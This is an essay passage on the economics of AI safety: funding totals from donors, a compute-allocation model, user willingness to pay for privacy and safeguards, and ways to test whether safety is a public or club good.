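Donors publish more, but often in forms that are hard to compare. The *AI safety funder bulletin* collects what several of them have said about their giving. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses organisations' websites to sort the 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) gives the amount promised to one research group. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

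| Funder or recipient | Amount | Where the figure comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview, 2025 | Over $60 million | A Longview staff member | Money it directed, including other donors' |
| Longview, 2026 | About $350 million | The bulletin's estimate, made by doubling the increase in the first half of the year | The same |
| Macroscopic Ventures, 2026 | $100 million | Its own job advertisement | Planned donations, perhaps to other causes too |
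| SFF, 2025 | About $29–34 million | An outside estimate | Grants to groups that work on AI |
| SFF, 2026 | $20–40 million | Its own announcement | Planned grants |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | Over $30 million | Its own announcement | Commitments received, some of them from SFF |

Adding these rows would count some money twice, because SFF is one of FAR.AI's funders. Promises also aren't the same as money spent.

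There is no agreed total for government spending on AI safety either. Funding for a public institute that tests models for dangerous abilities clearly counts. A grant to make medical AI more accurate might be counted in one country's figures but not in another's.

Counting staff avoids some of these problems but creates others. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put the field at about 1,100 full-time jobs, 600 of them technical. Its author says in the comments that the non-technical figure involved guessing what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety. A commenter objected that the count included Google DeepMind but left out other leading developers with safety teams. Counting research papers would be worse, because a developer that keeps its findings secret would appear to be doing nothing.

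Despite this uncertainty, safety spending is probably far below 1% of GDP. For the United States alone, 1% is about $290 billion a year. Anthropic's entire revenue, at its early 2026 rate, would cover about a ninth of that. If the risk is 5% or more and spending works as well as Jones assumes, the world is spending much too little. At a 1% risk, his model does not justify any spending once the cost is corrected, and the case for spending depends on finding measures that do a lot for little money.

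### Whether customers or research should pay for more

Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. In his scenario, the chance that humans lose control of AI is 75%. Shifting computing from customers to safety research until safety has 14.8% of the total lowers this chance to 58%, and using more of the safety computing early lowers it to about 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal use over 18 months.

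Taking the computing from capability research affects customers differently, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing that research would have released when it finished. Under Gan's main assumptions, the computing should come from customers if they could use more than about 37% of what research would have released, and from research as well if they could use less. The 75% is an assumption from the scenario, so these figures are useful for comparing the two sources of computing, not for predicting a catastrophe.

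In either case, customers bear some of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who have never used the model. Developers would find this easier if users were willing to pay for safety.

### What users will pay for

The most detailed recent evidence is about privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent chose six times between two invented subscriptions and could decline both. The subscriptions differed in price and in how the company handled conversations.

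| Feature | What users would pay per month |
|---|---|
| No human reads their conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| No training on their conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value of keeping humans out rose to $15.24. These payments are hypothetical, and people tend to say they would pay more than they actually would. Only 18% of the users said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies used their data. Zou found that users' knowledge of whether an assistant trained on their conversations predicted protective behaviour better than their concern did, and about 60% of users didn't know.

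Bidding experiments are more favourable to developers. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to what the guarantee was worth in theory, and people who chose personalised AI bid more than that. However, the label removed the risk completely, and a developer could rarely promise as much about its own security, let alone its model's behaviour.

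Trust matters too, but it doesn't automatically win customers. Among people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. People may stay with a less trusted assistant out of habit, because it costs less or because it suits their work. Among Claude's users, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had only heard of it. Users may have come to trust Claude by using it, or chosen it because they already trusted it.

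*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how much they would pay for AI agents and received about 2,400 usable answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, with odds about 1.5 times as high, but trust didn't significantly predict how much they would pay. This fits the idea that developers share a reputation, since all of them could lose paying customers if trust in AI fell generally.

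### Safety that users don't notice

All of these payments are meant to protect the payer. Users can understand the benefit of preventing a data leak, and companies can sell it. Users have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to write a convincing scam.

The two kinds of safety can conflict. Developers can have staff review suspicious conversations to catch people planning an attack, but Zou's users would pay most to avoid human review. A company that sold complete privacy would please its customers but might make bystanders less safe. It could reduce the conflict by having software do most of the screening and staff read only the most alarming cases.

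A user who asks an honest question about poisons is similarly worse off when the model declines to answer, while most of the benefit of a strict policy goes to potential victims. Zou's experiment didn't include refusals, so it doesn't measure how many customers a developer would lose by being strict. Counting complaints wouldn't measure this either, since someone who complains about a refusal may still keep their subscription.

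A choice experiment could directly measure whether users would accept some inconvenience for a safer assistant. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany chose between AI systems with different ethical traits for medical, financial or educational use. Researchers could offer a similar choice between an ordinary assistant and one that is harder for criminals to exploit but wrongly refuses one in fifty legitimate requests.

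Researchers who ask what people would pay for a safeguard should also ask how they would vote on a rule requiring every assistant to have it. Someone might refuse to pay $1 a month for a safer assistant, knowing that criminals would use another one, and still support a rule that cost every user $5. That person values the safety of bystanders but doesn't want to pay for it alone. If many people answered this way, low sales of safer models would be poor evidence that the public doesn't care about safety.

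### Why a spending gap can't identify the kind of good

Even if researchers established that developers spend too little on safety, they couldn't conclude that safety is a public good, because providers of a club good can also spend too little. In the running example, four developers who can't exclude anyone provide 10 units of safety when 100 would be best for them and their users. The company that sells a detection tool at one price provides 45 when 60 would be best for its users. The four developers need outside funding or an enforceable agreement, while the company's shortfall mainly calls for lower prices or user ownership.

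Data on how safety spending responds to a change, such as a rise in the number of users, would be more informative. If the example had six more users with the same needs, the company selling the tool would double its safety work to 90 units because it could charge more people, while the developers who can't charge anyone would stay at 10.

Free, donor-funded safety work would also help to show whether safety is a public good or a club good. If a foundation published a new testing method and developers cut their own spending by nearly as much as the foundation had spent, the method would look like a public good. If the foundation gave the method only to members of a club, developers outside it would have no reason to cut back. The rapid growth in donations could be a good test if developers published what they spent on similar work before and after.

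The most direct test is to see how spending changes when a safety measure becomes excludable. Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on a monitoring tool that it gives away and another $20 million on test methods that it publishes. It then starts charging for the tool. Two years later, it spends $35 million a year on the tool and $28 million on the test methods. The $8 million rise for the test methods suggests that spending on the tool would have grown by that much anyway, so charging may explain the other $7 million.

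Even this comparison could mislead, because a developer is most likely to start charging when it expects demand to grow. Better evidence would come from a change the developer didn't choose, such as a court striking down a patent or a law requiring companies to publish tests they had kept secret. If spending on the affected work then fell while other safety spending kept growing, that would suggest companies had funded some of that work because they could exclude others from using it.

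Researchers would need developers to report spending on each kind of safety separately, because increased spending on reliability could hide a cut in protection for bystanders. They would also need to watch what users do. Zou suggests comparing her survey's dollar values with how people respond when a company actually launches a privacy feature. The same comparison would be useful when a developer strengthens safeguards against misuse, particularly if it does so in some countries before others. If the developer lost few customers, it would have a much weaker excuse for leaving bystanders unprotected.
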